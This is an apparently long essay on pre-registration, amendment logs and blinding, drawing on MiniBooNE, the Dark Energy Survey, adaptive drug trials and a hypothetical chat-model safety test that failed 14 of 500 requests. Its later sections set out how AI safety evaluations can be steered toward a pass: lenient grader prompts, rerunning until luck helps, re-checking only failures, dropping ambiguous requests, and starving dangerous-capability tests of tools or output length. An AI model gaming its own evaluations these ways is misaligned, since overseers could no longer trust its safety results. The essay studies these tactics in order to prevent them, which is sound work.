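Particle physicists often hide the data that will settle a question until they have fixed the analysis. Physicists on the MiniBooNE experiment at Fermilab did this when searching for muon neutrinos that turn into electron neutrinos over about half a kilometre. An earlier experiment, LSND, had reported a similar change in antineutrinos, which would probably require a new kind of neutrino. *A Search for Electron Neutrino Appearance at the Δm² ~1 eV² Scale* (Aguilar-Arevalo, Bazarko et al., 2007) describes how the MiniBooNE physicists developed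 their analysis using only data that could contain almost no signal.

The researchers planned to fit neutrino energies from 300 to 3,000 MeV (million electronvolts). Before opening the hidden data, they had a computer fit the theory to them and report only how well the fit matched several measured quantities, not whether it had found any sign of the change they were looking for. The fit matched most of the quantities well, but its match to the visible energy was so poor that chance alone would produce a worse one only 1% of the time.

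The physicists suspected that the mismatch came from the lowest energies, where many other events look like electron neutrinos and are hard to model. They allowed themselves one more check, which showed the size of the mismatch in each energy band but not its sign, so they couldn't tell whether there were too many events or too few. They found no specific mistake in their background estimates. But raising the lower limit from 300 to 475 MeV would remove much of the background and reduce sensitivity only slightly, so they raised it and then opened the data.

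Between 475 and 1,250 MeV they counted 380 events, against an expected background of 358, give or take 35. If LSND's central estimate had been right, they should have seen about 163 events above background. Below the new 475 MeV limit they found 96 more events than expected, give or take about 26.

The physicists could not tell which answer their change would favour, but they made it because of something in the hidden data. Raufer (2008), in *Neutrino Oscillation Results from MINOS and MiniBooNE*, reports that the fit had been poor whether or not neutrinos were assumed to change type, so cutting out the bad region gave neither answer an obvious advantage, though it did make a good fit more likely. Assuming no change in type, the new fit had a probability of 93%, but that is weak evidence that the physicists understood their backgrounds, because they had removed the part they understood least.

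The collaboration had also built a second analysis under the same blindness rules, using energies down to 300 MeV. It gave very similar results on the main question, so readers didn't have to trust the new limit. Before unblinding, the physicists had chosen which analysis to present as their result by comparing their expected sensitivities.

MiniBooNE also published the events below 475 MeV, where it later put the excess at 3.0 standard deviations. Other physicists proposed explanations for the excess, which gave the collaboration a further reason to search with antineutrinos, according to *A Search for Electron Antineutrino Appearance at the Δm² ~1 eV² Scale* (2009). That search found no significant excess at low or high energies.

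### The Dark Energy Survey's change after unblinding

A change made after unblinding is harder to defend. The Dark Energy Survey's third-year analysis used the positions and shapes of galaxies to measure how matter clusters. According to *Dark Energy Survey Year 3 Results* (2021), the team designed and checked the analysis without seeing the cosmological results, and would unblind only if its checks of fit gave p-values above 0.01.

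After unblinding, the team found a problem with the two most distant of its six groups of foreground galaxies. With those groups included, none of the cosmological models it considered fitted the data, and the p-value was about 0.0005. The team removed both groups, and the p-value for the standard model rose to 0.04, above the unchanged threshold of 0.01.

This looks a lot like revision D, the proposal to drop "ambiguous" requests from the chat model's test. But the survey team had agreed beforehand to look for faults in the data if no model fitted at 0.01, although it apparently hadn't specified which data it would drop. It also disclosed the cut and reported that the problem made no significant difference to the quantities it wanted to measure. A second sample of galaxies, which shared fewer than 20% of its objects with the first, gave consistent values.

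The survey's measurements therefore don't depend much on the cut. However, its finding that the standard model fits acceptably depends on it more, since removing the worst-fitting data usually improves the fit. Revision D has a weaker case in every respect, because the team wants only a pass or fail from its test, and dropping the requests is meant to reverse that result.

The team could still try revision D blind. It would give all 500 requests, without the model's answers, to reviewers who don't know which ones the model complied with, and ask them to mark the ambiguous ones under a written definition. Suppose they marked 50. The limit for the remaining 450 would be 9 failures, so the model would pass only if at least 5 of its 14 failures were among those 50. If ambiguity were unrelated to the failures, this would happen less than 1 time in 100. Revision A could work similarly, with new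 graders scoring all 500 answers without seeing the first grades.

Neither version would be as blind as MiniBooNE's. The team already knows that the model is blocked, so a review can only help it or leave it blocked. The reviewers may also guess that it is blocked, since few teams would ask for a review after a pass.

### How much error is left to spend?

Sometimes researchers see from their results halfway through a study that the rest of the plan is wrong. In 2001 the statisticians Hans-Helge Müller and Helmut Schäfer published a method for this situation, the conditional error principle. The researchers calculate the chance that the original plan would still end in a false pass, given the data so far. They may then replace the rest of the study with any design whose false-pass rate is no higher than that chance.

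Suppose a drug trial has two stages of equal size and a one-sided false-pass rate of 0.025. Each stage gives a z-score, which is the measured effect divided by its standard error. The combined score, (z₁ + z₂)/√2, must exceed 1.96, so the two scores must add up to more than 1.96 × √2, or 2.77. If the first stage gives 1.0, the second must exceed 2.77 − 1.0 = 1.77. A useless drug will do that with a probability of about 0.038, so the researchers can change the rest of the trial as long as the new plan would pass a useless drug with a probability of no more than 0.038.

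| First-stage z | Second stage must exceed | False-pass rate left to spend |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.77 | 0.003 |
| 1.0 | 1.77 | 0.038 |
| 2.0 | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| 3.0 | −0.23 | 0.59 |

If the drug is useless, high first-stage scores are rare, and the last column averages 0.025 over all possible first-stage results. A redesign that stays within the column's value for the observed result can't raise that average, whatever prompted it.

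The principle forbids some changes that look natural. After a first-stage z-score of 1.0, the researchers might triple the second stage, pool all the patients and keep the usual cut-off of 1.96. The trial would then succeed if the second-stage patients alone gave a z-score above 1.69. A useless drug would do this with a probability of 0.046, which is more than the 0.038 the principle allows. The researchers can still triple the second stage if they require a z-score above 1.77 from its patients alone.

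The conditional error principle answers part of Rubin's objection that researchers can't list every sensible change in advance. They don't need the list, because the original plan sets one limit that applies to every change. But the plan has to be exact. If it leaves the sample size or the test open, the researchers can't calculate how much error probability they have left.

The chat model's team could have used the principle halfway through. If it had found 6 failures in the first 250 requests, the registered rule would have allowed 4 more in the remaining 250. A model with a true failure rate of 3% would have stayed within that limit about 13% of the time. If the purpose of the test was to stop models that fail 3% of the time or more, the team could have replaced the remaining 250 requests with 500 new ones and allowed 10 failures among them. A 3% model would pass that test 11% of the time,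 less often than under the registered rule.

Now that the team has all 500 answers, the original plan has no chance of passing the model, so any new rule that turns the same answers into a pass will raise the false-pass rate. Revision C, the corrected harm budget, avoids this only by changing which passes count as false. If the budget really allows a 3% failure rate, the team makes no error by passing a model that fails 3% of the time.

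Looking at data weakens later tests in other kinds of analysis too. When analysts condition a test on what they have already seen, as in *Inferactive data analysis*, each further look leaves less information for the test. An expert who runs a few established checks therefore usually has a more powerful final test than a student who tries every technique from a course.

### The draft guideline for drug trials

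Drug regulators are developing a common guideline for adaptive designs, in which a trial changes partway through in response to its own data. They are working through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), whose guidelines the FDA adopts and issues to companies. On 25 June 2025, ICH endorsed the draft, *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (E20), for public consultation.

EMA's *ICH E20 adaptive designs for clinical trials*, a page from the European Union's drug regulator, says the draft is about confirmatory trials that allow "pre-specified modifications of the trial design based on an interim analysis". The conditional error principle is broader because it also covers redesigns that nobody foresaw. A company that relied on the principle for an unplanned change would be going beyond what the draft mainly describes.

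The comments EMA collected, which went to the ICH working group, include requests for more worked examples and for explicit recognition of newer designs, such as platform trials. In mid-2026 the ICH assembly adopted a different document as final, an annex to its guideline on good clinical practice, according to *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*, a notice from the Swiss regulator Swissmedic. E20 was therefore still a draft before the assembly scheduled for 17 and 18 November 2026 in Prague.

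### New data and protected data

A team that has used up its data can collect more. The chat model's team could write new requests, register a rule for them and test the model again. The old result can't bias this test if the team draws the new requests in the same way as the old ones. If it chose easier requests, it would make the test easier to pass without changing the threshold.

But each new test adds another chance of a false pass. If the team allows itself two attempts at the registered test, a 3% model's chance of passing at least one rises from 11% to 22%. With five attempts, it is 46%. The team should therefore register how many attempts it will make and publish the failed ones.

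A larger retest adds much less error. Suppose the team used 2,000 new requests and kept the 2% limit, which allows 40 failures. A 3% model would pass this retest less than 1 time in 100, so its chance of passing at least one of the two tests would stay at about 12%. A 2% model would pass the retest a little more than half the time. If the team believes the 14 failures were bad luck, a larger retest is its best remaining option. But if the model's true failure rate is the 2.8% it scored, it will pass the larger test less than 2 times in 100.

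New data can be expensive, so people who build prediction software often reuse the same test set many times. They adjust the software after each score, and eventually it fits the quirks of that set. In 2015 the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a partial remedy, the reusable holdout. It divides the data into a training set, which the analyst may explore freely, and a holdout set, which only a program can read.

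The analyst asks the program for an average, such as the share of cases that a model gets wrong. The program calculates it on both the training set and the holdout. If the two figures differ by no more than a set tolerance, the program returns the training figure, and the analyst learns almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ by more, the analyst has probably fitted a quirk of the training set. The program then returns the holdout figure with a little random noise added, and counts that answer toward a fixed limit. It also adds noise to the comparison itself, so that the analyst can't work out the holdout figure from which kind of answer comes back. When the limit is reached, the program stops answering.

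An analyst can ask a huge number of questions this way as long as few of them use any of the budget. The method's guarantee requires independent cases, and it requires a lot of data because the added noise has to be small compared with the differences that matter. In a test of 500 requests, a failure rate of 2% has a standard error of 0.6 percentage points, so with the added noise the program would often fail to distinguish 2% from 3%. Vaccaro, who cites Dwork's work, points out that experiments on the behaviour of AI agents often have no test set to hold back, because the experiment is the evaluation.

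The chat model's team can't protect answers it has already read. For its next model, it could write a much larger set of requests and keep most of them behind a program of this kind while it trains and adjusts the model. This would give the team a reliable estimate of the failure rate at the end. Someone could still propose a higher limit after seeing the estimate, because a holdout protects only the data.

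## How does an append-only record of amendments work?

An append-only record preserves the original wording of a rule because the team can add dated entries but can't alter or remove old ones. Suppose the team whose chat model failed on 14 of 500 requests replaced the 2% limit in its plan with 3%. A later reader would see 14 failures against a limit of 15, which looks like an ordinary pass. In an append-only record, the same reader would see the original limit of 10 and a later entry, dated after the test, that raised it.

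The team also reports the result under both the original and the amended rule, so a reader who rejects the amendment can use the original result without repeating the analysis.

### What an entry contains

A good entry has seven fields. Most match Willroth and Atherton's table for reporting deviations, but the fields for what prompted the change and who approved it are extra. The entry for revision C, the mistyped forecast, might look like this.

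| Field | Entry for revision C |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The model failed the test, and a team member then checked the harm budget |
| What the team had seen | All 500 answers and the verdict |
| Old text | "At most 2% of 500 requests" (10 failures) |
| New text | "At most 3% of 500 requests" (15 failures) |
| Reason | The budget allows 600 harmful answers a month. The forecast was 20,000 harmful requests, but someone typed 30,000. Original forecast and calculation attached, both dated before the test |
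| Approved by | The head of testing, who knew the result. A colleague who did not know it checked every other input and found no errors |
| Effect on the verdict | Blocked under the old rule, passes under the new one. A model with a true failure rate of 3% now passes 57% of the time instead of 11% |

The trigger and the reason need separate fields. With only one field, the team could write "error found in forecast", which would be true but would hide that nobody had looked for errors until the model failed.

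The last field should give the verdicts under both the original and amended plans, not a prediction. *Introduction to Updating (Registrations)*, a guide from the Open Science Framework (OSF), a widely used registry, asks researchers to describe each change, its rationale and its impact on the study. In one sample entry, researchers switch from an ANOVA, which compares the averages of several groups, to the Kruskal–Wallis test, which compares ranks, because their data don't suit the ANOVA. They predict no change in the results because the new test is "more conservative". But Kruskal–Wallis sometimes gives the smaller p-value, for example when a few extreme values obscure a difference between the groups. Running both tests would show whether the switch changed the verdict.

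### What each tool can prove

*Entering Updates (Registrations)* explains that researchers update a plan on OSF by editing a copy of their earlier answers, and that they must fill in a justification before submitting it. OSF dates the new version and highlights the changes. The study's own administrators approve the update, so approval shows only that the team agreed to the change. *Updating Registrations* reserves updates for unexpected anomalies and events outside the researchers' control, though the ANOVA example shows that researchers can make such an update after looking at the data.

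PsychArchives keeps every version of a preregistration, each with its own timestamp and permanent identifier. It accepts new versions only before researchers have access to their data. This rule is stricter than OSF's, but neither site can verify whether a researcher already has the data.

ClinicalTrials.gov keeps every version of a trial's entry. Its history page lists the date of each version and the sections that changed, and a reader can compare two versions to see what was deleted and added. DataLookout's *How to Get Alerted When a ClinicalTrials.gov Record Changes* (2026) points out that a one-year delay in a trial's completion looks the same in the list as a corrected typo. The comparison shows what changed and when, but not what the people who made the change knew about the results.

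Few readers seem likely to compare a paper with the trial's full registry history. In *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, Holst, Haslberger and colleagues (2023) studied the registry histories of 1,746 randomised trials at German university medical centres and compared a random 292 of them with the published papers. In 55% of the 292, the primary outcome changed after the trial began, although most of these trials changed only details such as the timing of a measurement. In 14% of the 292, the outcome had changed but the latest registry entry matched the paper, so a reader would have needed the full history to notice. Only 2 of the 161 trials with any change reported it in the paper. *Completeness and consistency of primary outcome reporting in COVID-19 publications* found more openness in a smaller sample, where publications justified 8 of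 19 changes to registered primary outcomes.

Teams can also keep a plan in a version-control system such as Git, which tracks revisions. Git gives each revision a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. Each hash depends on the one before it, so nobody can alter an old revision without changing every later hash. However, the owner can rebuild the whole chain with false dates, and a reader who never saw the original hashes won't know.

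An outside timestamp closes that gap. The team sends the hash to a third party before the test and can keep the text private. OpenTimestamps, a free service, combines many hashes into one and records it in Bitcoin's public ledger, which thousands of computers copy. Todd, the developer of OpenTimestamps, estimates that the date is very likely accurate to within two or three hours. Anyone who later receives the plan can recalculate the hash and confirm that the text existed by that date.

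But a timestamp doesn't prove that no other version was timestamped. Todd gives the example of someone who timestamps two conflicting chat logs and waits to see which will be useful. The chat model's team could likewise timestamp one plan with a limit of 2% and another with 3%, then publish whichever one the model passed. To prevent this, the team needs a log whose entries outsiders can count. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) sets out an internet standard for logs of signed statements. An early draft, IETF's *SCITT Architecture* (2023), lets authors add statements but not delete or alter earlier ones. They may encrypt the contents, but the descriptive data about each statement must stay visible. If the log were public, a reader could see that the team had registered two plans, even if both were encrypted.

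### Five amendments in one day

A small experiment from May 2026 provides an example of such a log. Santiago tested whether preambles, the standing instructions given to an AI model before a coding task, change the quality of the code it writes, as judged by other language models. The experiment compared nine conditions, including one with no preamble, and its main run produced 1,260 pieces of code. Before that run, Santiago ran a series of trial checks and amended the registered plan five times, all on 22 May. Santiago's *Amendments to the pre-registration* lists the trigger, change and justification for each amendment, labelled A1 to A5.

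A log of 53 events also covers the whole experiment. According to Santiago's *Investigation logs*, a script numbers and dates each entry, and a rule forbids editing the file by hand. Neither the script nor the rule would stop someone who controlled the file from rewriting it.

**A1** replaced the rubric, the list of faults that the judges scored. In a trial batch of 30 pieces of code, none of the 11 faults that Santiago checked for appeared, because modern models almost never make them on this kind of task. Every preamble would have received the same scores, so Santiago could not have used the rubric to pick a winner. The new rubric covered things that do vary, such as how the code handles unusual inputs. Santiago kept the old rubric in the plan.

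A1 did change what the experiment measured, though. Santiago's *Worked Example* reports that, in later tests on one task, an expert preamble that asked for qualities outside the rubric scored 0.155 lower than no preamble, on a scale up to 1. The choice of rubric therefore partly determines which preambles do well.

**A2** dropped a task designed to tempt models into a particular fault. No model committed the fault under any preamble, so the task couldn't show whether a preamble helped models resist it. The original plan already had a recovery clause for this situation. A2 is the easiest of the five amendments to defend because Santiago had chosen the remedy before seeing the problem.

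**A3** added three reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, to the original seven models. It was a response to an objection that coding tools mostly use reasoning models, not to anything in the data. Santiago argued that analysing the two groups separately would preserve the original question. However, Santiago's *Pre-registration* says the amended plan counts the hypothesis as supported if the p-value is below 0.05 for all the models together, for the reasoning models or for the others. The original plan had only one group and so only one test. If preambles had no effect, testing two independent groups would give a false positive almost 10% of the time, and the combined test would raise that slightly. Santiago's summary of A3 doesn't mention this higher false positive rate. The extra tests didn't affect the verdict, because the p-value for all the models together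 was about 10⁻¹⁷.

**A4** fixed a technical fault. The same model, reached through the same service, had produced 6,258 tokens of reasoning on one call and none on another. Santiago set the amount of reasoning explicitly and recorded which company had handled each call. This change seems unlikely to favour any preamble.

**A5** is the most debatable amendment. When a single judge model applied the new rubric, its scores clustered at zero on 7 of the 9 qualities that applied to every task. Santiago brought in a panel of judges and told them that zero "should be uncommon" and that realistic code typically scores 1 or 2 on at least three of the nine. All nine qualities then passed a repeat check with three judges, in which each quality needed an average score of at least 1 on at least 10% of the code samples.

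Santiago justifies the change by saying that "the instrument was the problem, not the dimensions". The panel restored a design from an earlier experiment, and Santiago's *v1 vs v2* adds that the instruction did not tell the judges which way preambles should affect quality. This is a fair answer to the charge of rigging the comparison, because the differences between preambles would stay the same if the judges became equally harsh towards all the code.

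But it doesn't show that the new scores are right. Judges who expect to find faults may report some that aren't there, and the instruction could have produced the scores that the repeat check required. Santiago also changed the panel and the instruction together, so the check can't show which change worked. A better check would have used code with known faults, or compared the judges with human experts. Santiago acknowledges in *Limitations* that no human raters checked the scores.

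The plan limited the damage by giving the rubric only 10% of the weight in the headline score. Since the rubric runs from 0 to 5, a one-point difference between two preambles would change the headline score by 0.02. A5 matters more for the secondary finding that preambles affected seven of the nine qualities individually.

The largest change came before A1. In Santiago's first experiment, the registered score gave 65% of its weight to automatic code-analysis tools, and the experiment found no significant effect (p = 0.633). The judges' ratings alone gave p = 0.003 on the same data. Santiago then registered a new score without the automatic tools and tested it on new code. This is a legitimate use of a failed result because a chance pattern in the first data would be unlikely to recur in the second. The new score also narrows the claim to the effect of preambles on code as language models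 judge it, and an automatic measure still showed no effect. Someone who read only the five amendments would miss this change, though Santiago describes it openly elsewhere.

### What a complete log can still hide

A log contains only what people enter in it. Yamada's *How to Crack Pre-registration* (2018) describes researchers who finish an experiment and then register it as if it were new, repeat an experiment until it works, or register many nearly identical studies and publish the successes. An outside timestamp doesn't prevent the first, because it proves only that the plan existed by a certain date, and the data may already have existed by then. Yamada proposes that other laboratories repeat the work.

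A log also won't show when the team reinterprets the plan without changing its text, unless the team has agreed to record how it decides unclear cases.

Many small entries can add up to a large change. If the team raised its limit by one failure at a time, in five entries that each gave a modest reason, no entry would raise the chance of passing for a model with a 3% failure rate by more than about 10 percentage points. Together, they would raise it from 11% to 57%. Long histories occur in medicine. Among 123 trials with recorded changes, *Completeness and Changes in Registered Data and Reporting Bias* found a median of 4 changes and a maximum of 38. Each entry should therefore state its effect relative to both the original rule and the previous version.

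Disclosing a change also doesn't justify it. The team could fill in all seven fields for revision B, truthfully give its reason as "2% was only a round number", and still have no reason to prefer 3%.

The usual reply is that a log lets other people judge, so it doesn't need to settle the matter itself. The Center for Open Science, which runs OSF, accepts that revising a plan during data collection can introduce bias, but argues that a preserved record of the changes lets readers assess that bias. This is a good reason to keep a log, since nobody can challenge revision B without knowing that the limit used to be 2%.

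An append-only record is useful only if somebody reads it. *Some Data Indicating that Editors and Reviewers Do Not Check Preregistrations* examined the published peer reviews of 201 articles. At least one editor or reviewer mentioned the preregistration for 43% of the articles, but someone reported opening it for only 14%. Others may have opened it without saying so, but 14% is far below the 65% of manuscripts that editors told Willroth and Atherton they checked. A team that wants others to judge its amendment should print both verdicts beside the main result, so that readers see them without opening the log.

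## Why are safety evaluations of AI models easy to steer toward a pass?

The chat model's team registered 500 requests and a limit of 10 failures. It left other settings unspecified, including the hidden instructions the model receives, how many times it answers each request, and which model grades the answers. A team can turn a blocked result into a pass by varying these settings without amending the plan, so the changes would not appear in its append-only record.

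| Choice | How it can produce a pass |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Add instructions that make the model more cautious than it will be in use |
| Model version | Test several versions and report the safest |
| Sampling settings | Reduce the randomness in the answers, or rerun the test until luck helps |
| Number of attempts | Take one answer per request, although users can ask again |
| Tools and effort | In a dangerous-capability evaluation, give the model few tools or little time |
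| Grader | Pick a lenient grader model, or reword its instructions |
| Exclusions | Drop some requests, or leave out unreadable answers |
| Aggregation | Average a bad category of requests with several good ones |

Vaccaro lists 31 choices of this kind for experiments on AI agents. Many have no obviously correct setting, so a team can defend almost any setting it picks.

The effort a developer puts into testing matters most in dangerous-capability evaluations, where a low score is a pass. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, warns that a short limit on output cuts off a model's reasoning and lowers its score. A developer who wants a low score has less reason to find and fix this than one who wants a high score. The number of attempts also affects the result. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task in 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at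 least once in ten attempts.

### How far can the settings move a score?

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of a grader's instructions, all with the same definition of harm. One grader model then used each version to grade the same set of answers from six models to 400 harmful requests. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers graded harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, while GPT-4.1's stayed between 3.2% and 5.2%.

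MiniMax M2's results matter more for a team with a 2% limit, because they ranged from 0% to 4.2% across the 12 versions of the grader's instructions. The model would have passed under seven versions and failed under five, all of which told the grader to examine an answer claim by claim instead of judging it as a whole. Zhang had no human grades to compare with, so nobody can say which versions were right.

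Graders can also respond too little to their instructions. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini et al., 2026) tested 13 grader models and found that they seldom changed their verdicts when given a definition of safety that differed from their own. A team may therefore get grades based on a different definition of harm from the one it registered.

Gringras found that the scoring method could change the conclusion. An earlier version of the study detected refusals by keyword, although the registered plan called for a grader model. The keyword method would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. One effect on a DeepSeek model was −14.2 percentage points when scored by keyword and +3.6 when scored by the registered method.

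Question format also matters. When Gringras asked models the same questions about social bias, they gave safe answers 94.3% of the time in multiple-choice format and 99.2% in open-ended format. On sycophancy, the figures were 33.7% and 53.3%. Grading may explain part of these gaps, since only the open-ended answers went to a grader model. Scaffolds had no consistent effect across models. The scaffold that lowered safety overall made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse on sycophancy and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better, so a developer looking for a scaffold that raises its model's score would have to try several.

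Some settings change without anyone choosing them. Many open models receive the current date in their hidden instructions. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, varied only that date for six models on four tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and following instructions. Between two dates from 2024 to 2026, a median of 6.6% of the answers switched between right and wrong. The switches mostly cancelled out, so the overall score moved by about 2 points. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3% of the answers. None of the 11 widely used evaluation tools they examined fixes the date by default, so a team that reruns a test the next day may be running a slightly different test.

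### Why cheap reruns make the search easy to hide

Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) found that judging prompts by a single answer misclassifies 7.6% of them, and recommends using at least three answers per prompt.

Suppose the chat model always refuses 460 of the 500 requests and complies with each of the other 40 about 35% of the time. It will fail 14 requests on average, but it has a 12% chance of failing 10 or fewer in any one run. If the team runs the test ten times and reports only the best result, the model has a 73% chance of passing, and readers would think the test was run once.

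Three answers per request would make the result steadier, but the team would still have to choose how many harmful answers count as a failure. The model fails about 29 requests if one is enough, about 11 if two are required, and about 2 if all three must be harmful.

People can carry out such a search without meaning to. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examined embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that software can compare meanings. For most of the models, the reported score was higher than the median score across a range of plausible prompts. A developer may simply report the score from the prompt that worked best during development.

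Vaccaro's simulation shows how much choice a researcher can have over which results to report. Its 2,430 experiments tested whether language models show anchoring, a human tendency to let an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it. They covered every combination of nine models, three kinds of hidden instructions, three distances between the number and a sensible estimate, three ways of presenting the number, five questions and two rules for outliers. On the index used, 0 means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6. The results ranged from below 0, where estimates moved away from the number, to above 1.0. A researcher could pick three models that all showed human-like anchoring and present their agreement as a sign that the finding was robust.

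This spread overstates the freedom of a team testing one model, because models and questions may really differ in how prone they are to anchoring. Vaccaro ran 54 experiments for each combination of model and question, and some of the differences among those results may also be real effects of how the number was presented. Even so, 54 experiments give a team many chances to find the answer it prefers.

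Vaccaro proposes a registration form to limit this freedom. On it, researchers give the exact model version, sampling settings, limits on output and retries, and the full text of every prompt. If a model grades the answers, they also register its version and instructions. They state how they will treat refusals and unreadable answers, which analyses test a hypothesis, and what result will count as support. They must also disclose their trial runs, including how many prompts they tried and which models they tested.

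The economists Horton, Filippas and Manning see little point in registering a one-dollar experiment. They think registration suits traditional experiments, whose high cost already discourages researchers from trying many versions. Vaccaro replies that because cost no longer restrains researchers, registration has to. Researchers came to register reviews that combine published studies for the same reason, since anyone can reanalyse those studies at almost no cost.

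Vaccaro argues that publishing code doesn't solve this problem, because others can rerun the version of the experiment that the researchers chose but can't see the versions they abandoned. Publishing code helps even less with a release decision, because outsiders usually can't run a model before its release. With nobody else able to check, the chat model's team could get its 73% chance of a pass by spending ten dollars on ten runs.

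### Revision A: checking only the failures

Revision A reclassifies 5 of the 14 flagged answers as refusals, so the model passes with 9 failures. But nobody has re-read the 486 unflagged answers. If the grader missed a violation in 1% of those, there are about 5 more failures, which brings the count back to about 14.

Here, a miss rate of 1% means that the grader missed 5 of the 14 real violations. It would still have graded 490 of the 500 answers correctly, and its original count would have been right, because it would also have wrongly flagged 5 answers. Re-reading only the flagged answers corrects those false flags but leaves the missed violations uncounted, which makes the model look safer than it is. This is one-sided debugging, or looking for mistakes only where finding one would improve the result.

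Correcting only the grader errors that count against a model can loosen a test as much as raising the limit does. Suppose a model's true compliance rate is 3%, and the grader misses a third of these violations but wrongly flags an equal number of refusals. The violation count is right on average, and the model passes 11% of the time. If the team re-reads the flagged answers after every failed test and removes the wrong flags, the model passes 58% of the time, about as often as it would under revision B.

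Some evidence suggests that researchers react this way to bad news. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, asked six PhD students in machine learning what they would do if a model scored lower than expected on its final test. Most said they would look for the cause, often by checking whether the test data were unusual. Three described going back to the test data in ways that, if unreported, could bias the final score. The group was small, the question was hypothetical, and the interviewers didn't ask about a higher-than-expected score.

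Rerunning only the failures has the same effect as re-reading only the failures. For one small Llama model, Zahran and colleagues found that changing the date undid 15% to 32% of successful jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. If 32% of the chat model's 14 failures disappeared this way, 9 or 10 would remain and the model would pass. Some of the 486 refusals might become failures on the new date, but the team wouldn't have rerun those.

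Re-reading a small sample of the refusals is a poor substitute for re-reading them all. Two missed violations would be enough to block the model after revision A, and if the 486 refusals contain exactly two, a random sample of 100 will include neither 63% of the time.

### Revision D: would the team have dropped the requests after a pass?

If the model had passed, probably nobody would have looked for ambiguous requests to drop. The team also has no reason to look for ambiguous requests that the model refused, because those refusals count in the model's favour.

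Suppose 100 of the 500 requests are ambiguous, including 5 of the 14 that the model failed. If the team drops only those 5, the model has 9 failures in 495 requests and passes, because the 2% limit allows 9. If the team drops all 100 ambiguous requests, the model has 9 failures in 400 requests and is still blocked, because the limit is now 8.

The team can also apply the exclusion to earlier models. If its previous model passed with 9 failures, none of them on ambiguous requests, that model would now fail too. A team that really considers the 100 requests invalid should be willing to accept that result.

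The complaint behind revision D may still be right, since graders have more trouble with some requests than others. In Zhang's experiment, rewording the instructions changed the rate of harmful answers by up to 39.6 points for requests about copyright and not at all for harassment. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that grader models are generally poor at finding safety problems in advice on regulated subjects such as finance, and better at recognising explicit harm such as violence. But this is a reason to have people grade the difficult requests rather than remove them. Users will send these requests whether or not the test includes them, and passing a test without them only shows that a model is safe on the clear ones.

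### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy for one-sided debugging is to check passes and failures in the same way. The team could pre-register that people will re-grade every answer before anyone sees the score. At two minutes each, 500 answers would take about 17 hours, which is little work for a release decision. Re-grading is harder in larger studies, since the 60,112 results that Gringras analysed would take about 2,000 hours.

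A team can also report the result under every reasonable combination of settings. Gringras did this with 18 combinations of tests, models and ways of handling unreadable answers, and the most harmful scaffold significantly lowered safety in all 18, which is strong evidence that the finding didn't depend on those choices. But a release decision needs a single verdict, and the combinations may give different ones. Across Zhang's 12 versions of the instructions, MiniMax M2 averaged 1.6%, which is under a 2% limit, but its worst result was 4.2%. Vaccaro suggests registering both the list of settings and the rule for combining the results. Someone should also check the list, because a team could fill it with lenient versions.

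Locking the grader means registering its exact version and instructions and using only those. The team should lock the other settings too, including the date. When Zahran and colleagues did this, reruns gave identical answers. But a locked grader repeats its mistakes, so the team should compare it with human graders before registering it. Companies may also change how a model behaves without changing its name, so Vaccaro recommends saving every input and output.

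Held-out tests withhold some of the evidence until the settings are final. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose this for researchers who use language models to label data. The researchers register their prompts and settings, then run the analysis with the first suitable model released afterwards, so they can't have tuned their prompts to it.

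Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks where they knew the right answer. One was to find AI-written text among scientific reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. A set-up counted as producing a false finding if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written. Across 20 models and 11 set-ups, 73.9% of the false findings on this task disappeared with the next model, as did 72.7% on the other task. In the part of the experiment they had registered, 6 of 7 disappeared. About a quarter of the false findings in the full comparison survived, so the method only reduces the problem.

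A developer can't use this method on the model it wants to release, because the next model would be a different product. It could use the method for the grader, by registering the instructions and waiting for the next suitable grader model. This would cause a delay of unknown length, and nobody would yet have compared the new grader with people.

### Does pre-registration suit machine learning?

Some machine-learning researchers object to preregistration on the grounds that their work is mostly exploration. Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023), in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, present the debate as a dialogue between two invented philosophers. The sceptic argues that many projects begin with a wish to understand a model rather than a hypothesis, and that nobody could have predicted which patterns would be interesting. Søgaard and colleagues also point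 out that research on existing data has no obvious moment to register, whereas a clinical trial can be registered before the first patient is assigned a treatment. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, acknowledge a similar difficulty with tuning, where engineers try many training settings to see what works.

The usual reply is that researchers don't need to register exploration as long as they label it as such. Bell and Kampman suggest registering the method of tuning instead of the settings it will produce. Van Miltenburg and colleagues suggest exploring freely and then testing the finished model on new data. Hofman and colleagues designed a two-part form for this reason. Researchers register the question, the data and the measure of success before training. They can then revise the model as often as they like, and they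 register the final version and any changes to the first part before they open the test data.

These replies work well for a safety test before release. Building the chat model was exploratory, but by the time of the test the model is finished and the question is whether it may be released. The test also has a clear moment for registration, before the model answers the first request.

The sceptic also objects that researchers can register an experiment after running it, and this objection is harder to answer. A team can put 500 requests to its own model very quickly. Vaccaro's form asks researchers to disclose their trial runs, but a dishonest team could leave them out. A team could remove most of this doubt by having someone outside the company write the requests and withhold them until the team has registered every setting. The team would then have to trust that person to choose fair requests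 and keep them secret.

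## How has Anthropic changed its capability thresholds?

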